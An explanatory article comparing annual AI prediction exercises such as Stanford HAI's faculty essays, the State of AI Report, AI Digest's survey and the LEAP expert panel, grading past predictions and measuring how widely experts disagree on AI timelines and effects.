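# Expert Disagreement About Near-Term AI Progress in Annual Prediction Exercises

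## What annual AI predictions are and where experts agree

In annual AI prediction exercises, named experts or survey respondents say what they expect of artificial intelligence over the next year or few years. Universities, investors, forecasting groups and individual commentators publish them, many around the turn of the year. Nearly all contributors expect AI to keep advancing, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about when it will gain particular abilities and how much difference those abilities will make.

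Two predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, show the range of views. In December 2025, James Landay, a computer scientist who co-directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), said in Lynch's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (2025) that his "biggest prediction" was that there would be no AGI that year. On 8 October 2026, the venture capital firm Air Street Capital published its *State of AI Report* (2026), with nine forecasts for the following twelve months. The list, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes one forecast that reads in full "AGI 2027."

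Both could come true, because Landay was talking only about 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, had ruled out AGI for both 2026 and 2027, so he and Air Street Capital cannot both be right if they mean the same thing by AGI. It is hard to establish whether they do. Neither Landay's prediction nor the two-word entry comes with a definition or a probability.

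### Four kinds of exercise

HAI's exercise is the loosest in form. For the 2026 edition, Shana Lynch gathered short essays from eight Stanford faculty members in fields that include computer science, medicine, law and economics. None of them gave a probability or said what would count as being wrong, and the collection doesn't grade earlier editions. Some of it is hardly prediction, such as the contribution from computer scientist Diyi Yang, who mostly described the research she would like to see. But essays can cover subjects that don't yet have a measure, where a survey designer would have to invent one or leave the subject out. Landay, for example, expected "AI sovereignty", meaning countries' attempts to make themselves independent of foreign AI providers, to gain a lot of momentum, though he said the term isn't well defined.

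The State of AI Report, by contrast, has ended every edition since 2018 with a short list of flat statements about the next twelve months. One of the current nine is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. A year later, the people who wrote the list mark each item as a hit, a partial or a miss and print a line of justification. The State of AI Report (2026) defines a partial as a prediction that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size. It advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", since the graders are marking their own work. The report's editor, Nathan Benaich, who founded Air Street Capital, also has a financial interest in the subject. In his launch essay for the *State of AI Report 2026*, he writes that he has invested in AI companies since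 2013, and he uses several of them as examples.

The list doesn't include confidence levels. Air Street Capital deliberately picks events that don't usually happen, reasoning that a forecaster who always predicts nothing unusual will score well but tell nobody anything. That policy is defensible, but it makes "AGI 2027" hard to interpret, because Benaich may think it 80% likely or unlikely but worth recording.

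AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, runs an open survey of AI predictions. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on the first edition, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most questions asked respondents to predict a figure as of 31 December 2025, such as the best score on a particular test or the combined revenue of three AI companies. The organizers promoted the survey on Twitter, on their mailing list and through their own networks, which affected who responded. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so roughly one respondent in seven had more. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than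 people. The respondents were interested and often well informed, but they weren't a representative sample of the field.

Eli Lifland, one of the three organizers, was in charge of deciding how each question had turned out and choosing the scoring method. He says in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the announcement of the second edition, that he stayed anonymous on the public leaderboard for that reason. Events outside the organizers' control can still make a question impossible to check. One question was about the risk level that OpenAI would report for its models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, so there was no reported level to check forecasts against.

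The fourth exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to survey every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, alongside 60 people with outstanding forecasting records and 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays them for taking part and adds prizes for accuracy. Participants give probabilities, numbers or dates, and explain their reasoning in writing. The questions reach much further ahead than those in the other three exercises, from the end of 2025 to 2040 and in some cases to 2100, so many of the forecasts can't be checked for years. For some questions no outside data will ever exist, so the institute will use the panel's own later answers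 to resolve them.

LEAP's main addition is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists the familiar weaknesses of one-off expert surveys: the framing of a question affects the answers, the people who reply may not be representative, and respondents anchor on the first figure they see. A repeated panel doesn't fix all of these, but it lets researchers see whether a shift in the average comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. In time, it may also show which experts respond best to new evidence.

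### The vocabulary of forecasting

Here, a forecast is a prediction stated as a probability, a number or a date so that someone can check it later. For example, the median answer in the AI Digest survey was that the best score on OSWorld would be 60% by 31 December 2025. "AI will get much better at using computers" is a prediction but not a forecast, because it includes no probability, number or date.

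OSWorld is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. It has 369 everyday tasks on an ordinary computer, such as updating a spreadsheet from screenshots of receipts, and the score is the percentage that a system completes. Computer science students complete about 72%.

Resolution means deciding how a question turned out, using criteria the organizers fixed in advance. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only scores from a single attempt at each problem. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model while the survey was open, but according to Binksmith and colleagues, the model had taken the best of five attempts, so the score didn't count. Without such a rule, two forecasters could each claim that the same announcement proved them right.

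Writers on forecasting use the word "median" in two senses without saying which they mean. A group's median is its middle answer. If five people predict scores of 30, 45, 60, 62 and 90, the median is 60, and it would still be 60 if the last person changed her answer to 75. One person's median is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The phrase "the median expert expects" usually combines the two, because the organizers collect each expert's own median and then take the middle one.

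Percentiles extend the idea to the rest of a person's expectations. A forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below her 25th percentile and a 75% chance of falling below her 75th. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, supposing that happened before 2100. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the price of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Reporting only the 2050 date leaves out the 26-year range between the other two. By these answers, Landay's prediction for 2026 was a safe one, while "AGI 2027" is far from the middle of the panel's range.

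The panel's forecasters with outstanding records are known as superforecasters. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Others qualified through their results on a public forecasting site. They earned the label for skill at questions about elections, wars and treaties, which may or may not carry over to AI.

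### Agreement on direction

Contributors to all four exercises broadly expect AI to keep improving, including most of the cautious ones. Landay called data center investment "a very speculative bubble" and thought developers were running short of good training data, but in the same essay he expected AI video tools to come into real use and more effort to go into small models that perform better on carefully chosen data. His colleague Angèle Christin, who studies communication, thought AI's impact would often be moderate, making some work more efficient and some more tedious. Marcus wrote of diminishing returns from making language models bigger, but he thought a rival approach was on the rise, one that combines neural networks with classical symbolic methods.

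Murphy and colleagues surveyed experts on the share of US working hours in which people would be using generative AI in 2030. Even the median expert's 25th percentile forecast, a deliberately low figure, was 9%, about double the 4.1% that economists had estimated for late 2024.

This agreement is less informative than it seems, because people with very different forecasts can share it. At the end of 2024, the best score on OSWorld was 24.5%. Someone who expected it to rise by 2 points in a year and someone who expected it to rise by 50 would both have agreed that AI would get better at using computers. The first forecast implies an assistant that fails at almost three in four tasks, while the second implies one that outscores the students tested on the benchmark. An employer deciding whether to hire would want to know which forecast to believe, and the prediction they share doesn't help with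 that.

Some of the apparent consensus comes from how benchmark questions are usually worded. AI Digest and LEAP both ask for the highest score that any system will have reached by a certain date. The record on a fixed set of tasks can't fall, so every coherent answer is at or above today's figure, whatever the respondent thinks of AI.

Forecasters who agree on the direction of AI progress can also share a mistake about its speed. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

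### Timing, capability and effect

Experts still disagree about several different things, and people who argue about "AI progress" often have different ones in mind. The simplest disagreement is about timing. LEAP's experts forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, and the median expert expected the best system to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so a later set might prove harder, but the experts correctly expected improvement and were years too late on the date. Forecasters also predict some events too early. In 2018 Benaich's report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become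 an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The following edition counted that as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls.

People can also disagree about which abilities will advance. AI Digest's respondents gave separate forecasts for machine-learning research, software repair, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics, and someone can expect fast progress in one but not the others. As a group, they were too cautious about cybersecurity in 2025 and, as Epoch AI found, somewhat too optimistic about software repair, so a single rating of their overall optimism would have hidden both errors.

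Other predictions concern what happens to jobs, medicine, company revenue or public opinion once a capability exists. Knowing an expert's view of the technology helps least in anticipating these predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Two economists can expect the same systems in the same year and still disagree widely about growth and employment, and a better forecast of benchmark scores would do little to resolve that disagreement.

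## What Stanford HAI faculty predicted for 2023 to 2026

HAI published faculty predictions each December from 2022 to 2025. The four editions contain 26 contributions from 17 people: four for 2023, seven each for 2024 and 2025, and eight for 2026. Russ Altman, a bioengineer, is the only person who contributed to all four, and Landay contributed to the last three. The edition for 2027 had not appeared by 6 December 2026, but the earlier ones came out between 8 and 23 December.

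HAI has published no grades for these predictions, but most are now old enough to check. Contributors often expected useful products too soon, and from late 2024 Landay expected the underlying models to improve more slowly than they did. Below, a prediction counts as "right but early" if what it described happened, or mostly happened, after the year in question. It counts as "too vague" if almost any outcome would have satisfied it.

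| Year | Contributor | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Christopher Manning | Better foundation models | Right |
| 2023 | Percy Liang | AI video that viewers can't tell from the real thing | Right but early |
| 2024 | Peter Norvig | Agents that book and plan for their users | Right but early |
| 2024 | James Landay | Big new video models and more deepfakes | Too vague |
| 2024 | Erik Brynjolfsson | Mass adoption by companies, with some productivity gains | Right but early |
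| 2025 | James Landay | Large models improving much more slowly | Wrong |
| 2025 | Russ Altman, James Zou | Teams of AI agents | Right but early |
| 2025 | Nigam Shah | Shared benchmarks become mainstream in healthcare | Wrong |
| 2026 | James Landay | No AGI | Right |
| 2026 | James Landay | Models still leveling off | Wrong |
| 2026 | James Landay | Video tools come into real use | Too vague |
| 2026 | James Landay | Failed projects and patchy productivity gains | Right |
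| 2026 | Curtis Langlotz | A "ChatGPT moment" in medicine | Too vague |
| 2026 | Nigam Shah | AI developers bypass hospitals and go straight to users | Too vague |
| 2026 | Erik Brynjolfsson | Frequently updated dashboards of AI's economic effects | Right |
| 2026 | Erik Brynjolfsson | Measurement replaces argument | Wrong |
| 2026 | Angèle Christin | Moderate effects in many cases | Right |
| 2026 | Angèle Christin | An AI bubble that doesn't get much bigger | Wrong |

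### Model progress

Manning, who was then directing Stanford's AI laboratory, made the safest prediction in the first edition, Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in 2023 in AI* (2022). He expected foundation models, the large models that can handle many different tasks without further training, to keep getting better, and only a standstill would have proved him wrong. Developers had mostly been collecting more training data, and he thought they would put more work into cleaning it. He also thought better algorithms would allow still larger models. Manning was right. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in AI in 2024* (2023), opened by describing 2023 as a year of major advances.

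Landay made a riskier prediction two years later in Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024), where he described large models as "asymptoting", meaning that their progress was flattening out. He said new models were arriving less often and improving much more slowly on many tasks. He suspected that developers had already used so much data that little was left to gain, and that synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other systems, had disappointed. He didn't foresee an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, because the existing models were useful. But he thought people who extrapolated from past progress to AI doing everything would have to wait for a breakthrough in the models' basic design.

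Progress sped up instead. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In the same month, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. HAI's own figures for practical work are equally hard to reconcile with a plateau. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026. Their success rate on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

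Landay's prediction for 2025 was wrong, but many AI researchers also expected slow progress. Todd cites a survey from the same month, December 2024, in which more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Progress was also very uneven. In April 2026 Lynch still listed telling the time, financial analysis and multi-step planning among the things AI did badly, and someone who mostly used it for those tasks might have thought Landay was partly right.

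Landay used the word "asymptoting" again for 2026, but this time he based it on smaller models that were better than the huge ones. If a small model can beat a huge one, size has become a poor guide to ability, but ability itself may be rising as fast as ever. Both of his essays also claim that good data is running out. That claim has some support from AI100, a long-running study based at HAI that asks a panel of experts every five years where AI stands. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel's November 2026 report shows that it thought developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the most advanced models cost too much. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

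Landay may have been right about a shortage of human-made data but wrong about its effects. Todd counts four sources of recent progress: the initial training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning (further training by reward), extra computing time while a model works on its answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. The shortage mainly threatens the first. The dispute is over how much progress the other three can produce without that data, and through September 2026 they produced a great deal. Landay also expected developers to put more effort into small, carefully chosen datasets. They may well have done so, but nobody publishes a measure of it.

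His prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2026 looks right with less than four weeks of the year left, and it was a safe prediction judging by the LEAP experts' answers.

### Agents

Norvig, a computer scientist and education fellow at HAI, said that 2023 had been the year of chatting with AI and that in 2024 agents would "get stuff done for you". His examples were making reservations, planning a trip and connecting to other services.

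Landay's essay of December 2024 is a fair check on Norvig's prediction because it appeared as the year the prediction covered was ending. Landay wrote that Anthropic's Claude could now operate a person's computer to put a meeting on the calendar or help buy a plane ticket, but that the first versions of such tools hadn't been successful and he was only now seeing more potential. So the ability existed by the end of 2024, but the dependable helper Norvig had in mind did not. The best system on OSWorld still failed about three in four tasks. Terminal-Bench doesn't test booking a holiday, but it does test whether an agent can finish a job, which the early versions couldn't do. Scores on it jumped in 2025 and early 2026, which suggests Norvig was a year or two early.

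For 2025, Altman and Zou both predicted that AI systems would work in teams. Altman imagined a "general contractor" model that deals with the customer and subcontracts parts of the job to expert models, some of which might negotiate with one another. Zou, who works on biomedical data science, had already built an example with his colleagues. In their Virtual Lab, an AI agent acting as the professor leads others with roles such as chemist and biologist, while a human researcher gives high-level feedback. The team had designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and laboratory tests confirmed that they bound to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus.

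Read loosely, Altman's prediction that such systems would start to appear had come true before he made it. Zou went further and predicted a significant shift in 2025 from single models to teams, which he considered more reliable and effective. It is still doubtful that teams are better as a general rule. In June 2026 Stanford HAI reported on research in which two coding models working together did worse than one alone. This doesn't refute Zou, who had in mind teams with a leader to assign the parts and a human to supervise, but it does suggest that the benefit depends on how the team works. The shift did happen, though it took longer than Zou predicted. By September, *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, Stanford HAI's account of a faculty discussion, described new systems as increasingly able to work in groups, sometimes in ways their developers struggle to predict.

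In the 2025 edition, Landay predicted that improvement in single large models would slow, and Zou predicted a shift toward combining models in teams. These predictions are compatible, since a stall in single models would have given people even more reason to try teams.

### Video

Liang, who directs HAI's center for research on foundation models, expected video to be a big focus in 2023. He thought that viewers might become unable that year to tell whether a person or a computer had made a video, at least for short clips. He said the obstacle was keeping long footage consistent.

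In the 2024 edition, Landay and Norvig disagreed about timing. Landay expected big new models that year, "particularly in video generation", and with them more deepfakes, faked recordings in which real people appear to say things they never said. Norvig expected only steps in that direction and said it would take more than one year because developers didn't yet have enough processing power. Landay's later assessment supports Norvig's forecast. In December 2025, he said there had been many advances in AI video that year "but they weren't very good".

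Landay thought that was about to change, based on a single student project. A team in one of his classes had used AI to make a video that would normally need actors and special locations. He found it pretty good despite some problems, and concluded that the tools were finally good enough for real uses in 2026. Four months later, Lynch still listed coherent, realistic video among the things AI struggled to generate. The two views are compatible, since an advertisement may need only a few good seconds of video. But a handful of commercials would be enough to fulfill the prediction of "real uses", and "big new models" was no harder to fulfill. Liang's prediction was bolder because it depended on whether viewers could tell that a video was AI-generated. By Landay's account, they usually still could in 2025, so Liang was at least two years early.

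### Medicine

Langlotz, a radiologist, predicted that medical AI would soon have a "ChatGPT moment," when models would be trained on healthcare data at something like chatbot scale. He expected this to make medical AI more accurate and help doctors diagnose rare diseases. Of all the predictions in the four editions, his came with the clearest explanation of what would cause the change. Until recently, developers of medical AI had to pay experts to label their training data, for example by marking each mammogram as benign or malignant. Self-supervised learning, the method behind commercial chatbots, makes training cost far less because models learn from unlabeled data. Medicine has been slower to benefit because researchers have to protect patients' privacy, which makes it hard to assemble enough records.

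"Soon" could mean 2026 or 2030, and Langlotz didn't say how anyone would recognize the moment. Judging by evidence from the spring of 2026, it doesn't seem to have arrived. Lynch reports that software for writing up patient visits spread widely in 2025, and that doctors in several hospital systems spent up to 83% less time on notes. That is a kind of mass adoption, but the software does office work and has little to do with the diagnostic models Langlotz described. Lynch called the value of other clinical AI speculative.

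Shah, chief data scientist for Stanford's health system, predicted for 2025 that shared and transparent benchmarking would become mainstream, so that hospitals could check developers' claims. The best evidence against him is a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, which Lynch also describes. Nearly half the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Some of that research must be older than his prediction, so the review alone can't settle whether he was right. But in a gloomier essay a year later, Shah expected researchers' ability to keep up through good benchmarking to be "stretched thin". Better benchmarks existed but had not become normal practice. In October 2026, Stanford HAI published an article by Shah and Jonathan Chen on three years of building harder and more realistic medical benchmarks.

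For 2026 Shah predicted that AI developers, frustrated by how slowly health systems make decisions, would offer free applications directly to users. The prediction is plausible, since he named two companies whose work already pointed that way, but it is very hard to score because he didn't say how many more such applications would count as success. In the same edition, Altman described hospital executives facing a "tsunami of noise" from startups and expected hospitals to begin developing ways to evaluate the startups' products. These predictions and Langlotz's could all be right, even though his may sound more optimistic, because they address different questions. Langlotz was writing about how accurate the models would be, Shah about how products would reach people, and Altman about how a hospital should choose among them.

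### Work and the economy

Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, predicted in December 2023 that companies would adopt AI in large numbers in 2024 and begin to see some of the productivity benefits they had hoped for. He also thought AI would rarely automate a whole job and would mostly extend what people could do.

Adoption did come, mostly a little later than predicted. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of US adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. The evidence for productivity gains is weaker. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns as of November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*, on a conference held that autumn, quotes Brynjolfsson as never having seen "such a gap between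 the capabilities and what's actually on the ground".

Brynjolfsson's main prediction for 2026 was that "AI economic dashboards" would appear, drawing on payroll and usage data and updated monthly, where researchers used to wait years. His own laboratory launched three on 10 June 2026. One tracks employment each month through records from the payroll company ADP, one tracks adoption by workers and firms, and one checks for signs of an AI-driven economic takeoff (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The prediction was correct, but it is weak evidence of his foresight because he was in a position to make it come true.

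A dashboard that his laboratory didn't build provides better evidence. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) developed the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* with the state's employment department to follow AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson had expected policymakers to take up such tools, and a state government helped make this one. He had also expected executives to check their AI exposure figures every day alongside revenue. There is no sign that they do, and monthly payroll data would show them nothing new on most days.

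He was wrong that arguments about AI's economic impact would "finally give way to careful measurement", because people can now cite one project's dashboard to argue that AI is reducing employment and the other's to argue that it isn't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Padilla (2026), in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*, reported that the first findings in California showed no rise in unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations. These results are compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, and people who have never been hired usually can't claim unemployment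 insurance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who built the dashboards, write that their data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. Surveys also disagree about how many people use AI at work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, the website that hosts the dashboards, shows one recent survey in which use fell and two in which it kept rising toward 50%.

Landay and Christin were less hopeful about what AI would do for the economy in 2026. Landay expected more companies to say that AI hadn't made them more productive, except in areas such as programming and call centers, and expected to hear about many failed projects. The AI100 panel's finding on returns fits his productivity prediction well. The exception he made also fits, since Lynch reports productivity gains in many of the fields where young people's jobs are disappearing, and names software development and customer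 service as fields where those jobs are shrinking. Nobody has a count of failed projects, but Landay had the overall picture right. Christin expected moderate effects in many cases, which has held up too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth and sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation, although the effects on young workers in exposed jobs are starting to look more than moderate.

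These three contributors to the 2026 edition mostly disagree less than it seems. Brynjolfsson predicted better ways to measure AI's effects, while Landay and Christin predicted what the measurements would show. Both can be right, because good measurements can show a small effect. Their one conflict is that Brynjolfsson thought the debate would move on from whether AI matters to how quickly its effects were spreading, while Landay and Christin were still asking whether AI was worth the money.

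Landay and Christin both used the word "bubble". Landay expected investment in data centers to continue through 2026 but thought it couldn't absorb all the money in the world forever. He was right about 2026, and his second claim can't be checked because he gave no date. Christin thought the bubble wouldn't necessarily burst but "might not be getting much bigger". By the most obvious measure, investment, it got much bigger. Lynch reports that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than the year before, and in November 2026 Stanford HAI reported that AI investment had passed $1 trillion. Christin could answer that a bubble means prices have run ahead of value, and that more spending doesn't prove the gap has widened. Revenue has also grown. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters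 had expected for the end of the year. The AI100 panel still judged that AI was "not yet paying its way".

### UC Berkeley's list for 2026

The comparable list from the University of California, Berkeley, also starts with a bubble. Jason Pohl of the university's news service asked 11 campus experts to describe, in 100 words and a short phrase, the developments they would be monitoring in 2026. He did not ask them for predictions, and several named worries or hopes.

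Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, wrote that "many observers" saw a bubble about to burst. Their reasons, he said, were underwhelming revenues, an apparent plateau in the performance of large language models, and theoretical limits on how efficiently such models could learn. Russell was reporting this view rather than forecasting a plateau himself, and he used it to set up a dilemma. If the bubble bursts, he argued, the economic damage will be severe. If it doesn't, that will be because breakthroughs have brought AI close to AGI, which developers have no convincing plan for controlling. He considered the second outcome far more dangerous.

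The evidence against Landay's slowdown counts equally against the observers' plateau, and later events have also gone against their point about revenue. Russell's dilemma is harder to score because neither half has a date and "close to" AGI is vague. It also omits a third possibility, that systems well short of AGI could earn enough to sustain the boom. But models are improving quickly and investment is still growing, so events in 2026 have moved toward the outcome that worried him more.

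The psychologist Alison Gopnik expected people to realize that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. She and Landay would agree that AGI didn't arrive in 2026, but Landay treated its arrival as a question of timing, while Gopnik's view implies that it can never arrive. Ken Goldberg, who works on robotics, was concerned about claims that humanoid robots would soon replace human workers, since researchers have far less data for training robots than for training chatbots. His caution looked justified in April, when robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Lynch's summary. Camille Crittenden, who directs a technology research institute at the university, expected video and audio manipulation to go mainstream in 2026. Liang had suggested that something very similar would happen in 2023.

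Most of the other Berkeley contributors wrote about harms, including companion chatbots for small children, court demands for people's chat logs and software that rates employees by how they speak. HAI's 2026 edition did not discuss workplace surveillance, and hospital software was missing from Berkeley's list. Each list depends heavily on whom the editors asked, so these differences do not show that the two universities disagree about what matters.

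### Strengths and limits of the format

These collections are most useful when a contributor explains a choice that outsiders wouldn't know existed. Altman's essay for 2026 describes two ways of building scientific models. With "early fusion", developers train one large model on every type of data at once. With "late fusion", they build separate models for, say, DNA, RNA and proteins and join them afterward, so they can replace the DNA model without rebuilding the others. He thought researchers might find out within a year which works better. A general survey of AI progress is unlikely to include that question. A contributor's reasoning is also useful when the prediction fails. Landay explained why he expected a slowdown, so a reader can accept his point about data and still reject his conclusion. A forecast of low benchmark scores without an explanation wouldn't allow that.

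The format's main weakness is that contributors don't have to say how sure they are. Liang said that viewers "may" lose the ability to spot AI video. Given the outcome, that was a reasonable prediction if he meant a 20% chance but a large mistake if he meant 80%. Altman's "may get clarity" has the same problem. Contributors rarely give deadlines either. Across all four editions, only Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, gave a firm date within a year. She wrote that California and Colorado would have adopted rules on automated decision-making by the middle of 2024, which anyone can check.

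Some contributors state hopes, which readers can mistake for forecasts when both appear in the same list. In the 2024 edition, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li hoped that Congress would pass AI legislation, while Landay predicted that it wouldn't pass much in an election year. They could still have agreed about the odds. Other contributors predict the success of their own work, as Zou did with agent teams and Brynjolfsson did with dashboards, so they know the subject well but are unlikely to be neutral about it.

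The editors have an influence too. Stanford HAI says that Lynch, its head of content, interviewed the experts for the 2026 edition. She introduced their predictions by saying that the experts "converge on a striking theme", the move from evangelism to evaluation. Brynjolfsson, Nyarko and Altman all wrote about measuring AI's effects, but Langlotz predicted a leap in medical AI, and Landay's longest passage was about national independence from foreign providers. The eight contributors came from a large faculty, so the theme may reflect who was selected as much as it reflects expert opinion.

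Finally, contributors don't have to revisit their earlier predictions. Landay predicted a slowdown twice without mentioning how the first prediction had turned out. The State of AI Report's editors grade their own predictions, which makes the grading lenient, but they do publish the results. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) notes that they reported two hits, five partials and three misses for the previous year's ten predictions. If HAI asked each returning contributor to spend one paragraph on last year's essay, it would take little effort and would show readers whose explanations have held up.

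## How much experts disagree, measured on one panel

None of the Stanford contributors gave a probability, so their essays can't show how far apart they were. LEAP can, because its members all answer the same questions with numbers. The organizers also ask for a range around many of those numbers, which helps distinguish two reasons a panel's answers can vary widely. Its members may each be very unsure, or they may be fairly confident of different things. If they are all unsure, a government should prepare for a wide range of outcomes whichever expert it consults, but if they are confident of different things, its plans will depend on whom it asks.

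### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. In computer science, they invited the most-cited authors in AI and researchers who had been lead authors on highly rated papers at two major conferences. They also invited economists with widely cited work on technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. The industry invitees had helped build leading models or worked at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy invitees were researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could also recommend colleagues.

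The panel includes 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the four groups count equally.

The researchers approached people from lists that grew to about 4,000 names across the four groups, and 280 of those people completed at least one survey. Industry was the hardest group to recruit, with 57 of 1,640 people taking part. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitation list but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the list and 28% of those who answered.

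Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who were underrepresented, as opinion pollsters do. The correction barely changed the results. The typical shift in the expert median across all the questions was zero, and the largest was about four-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary). But weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded. If the lab employees who found time for a survey think differently from those who didn't, giving more weight to those who responded won't reveal the difference.

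Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts who complete a full year of surveys earn $2,000, plus any prizes. Not every participant answers every survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts completed the second survey, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025.

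When a question is about a quantity, such as a benchmark score, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The scoring rule penalizes a 25th percentile that is 10 points above the outcome three times as much as one that is 10 points below it. The penalties are reversed for the 75th percentile and equal for the median. A panelist's best strategy is therefore to report what she believes. But forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, so the rule gives panelists little reason to take extra care over a question about 2040.

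Panelists also see background information and recent figures before they answer. This saves them time, but as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, it makes their forecasts less independent. If everyone starts from the same number, their answers may be closer together than their opinions are. The number can also be out of date. For AI use at work, panelists saw a starting figure of 2% of working hours, but a later version of the same study implied about twice that.

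### The spread behind the medians

The table gives three forecasts from the first three surveys, all from 2025. The third column shows the middle half of the experts' central forecasts, so a quarter of experts were below that range and a quarter above. The fourth shows a typical expert's own range, from the median of all the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of all their 75th percentiles.

| Question | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Typical expert's own range |
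|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9–30% | 9–28% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% |
| Share of revenue from newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10–50% | 10–43% |

The last two columns are very similar in every row. A typical expert's uncertainty about her own answer is about as large as the spread of her colleagues' answers.

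The experts disagreed most about AI-discovered drugs. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its development relied heavily on AI techniques and probably wouldn't have happened without abilities that AI gained after 2022. A quarter of experts expected such drugs to bring in at least half of new-drug revenue in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. The median was 25%, so a drug company that planned around it would be using a figure that many of the experts thought was wrong by a factor of two or more.

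Experts seemed to agree much more about FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark. The best score was 19% when they answered. The median expert expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030, a quarter expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%. But the 94% score that Todd reports for September 2026 was already higher than at least three-quarters of the panel expected by the end of 2030. The spread of a panel's forecasts shows how much its members disagree, but not how wrong they are as a group.

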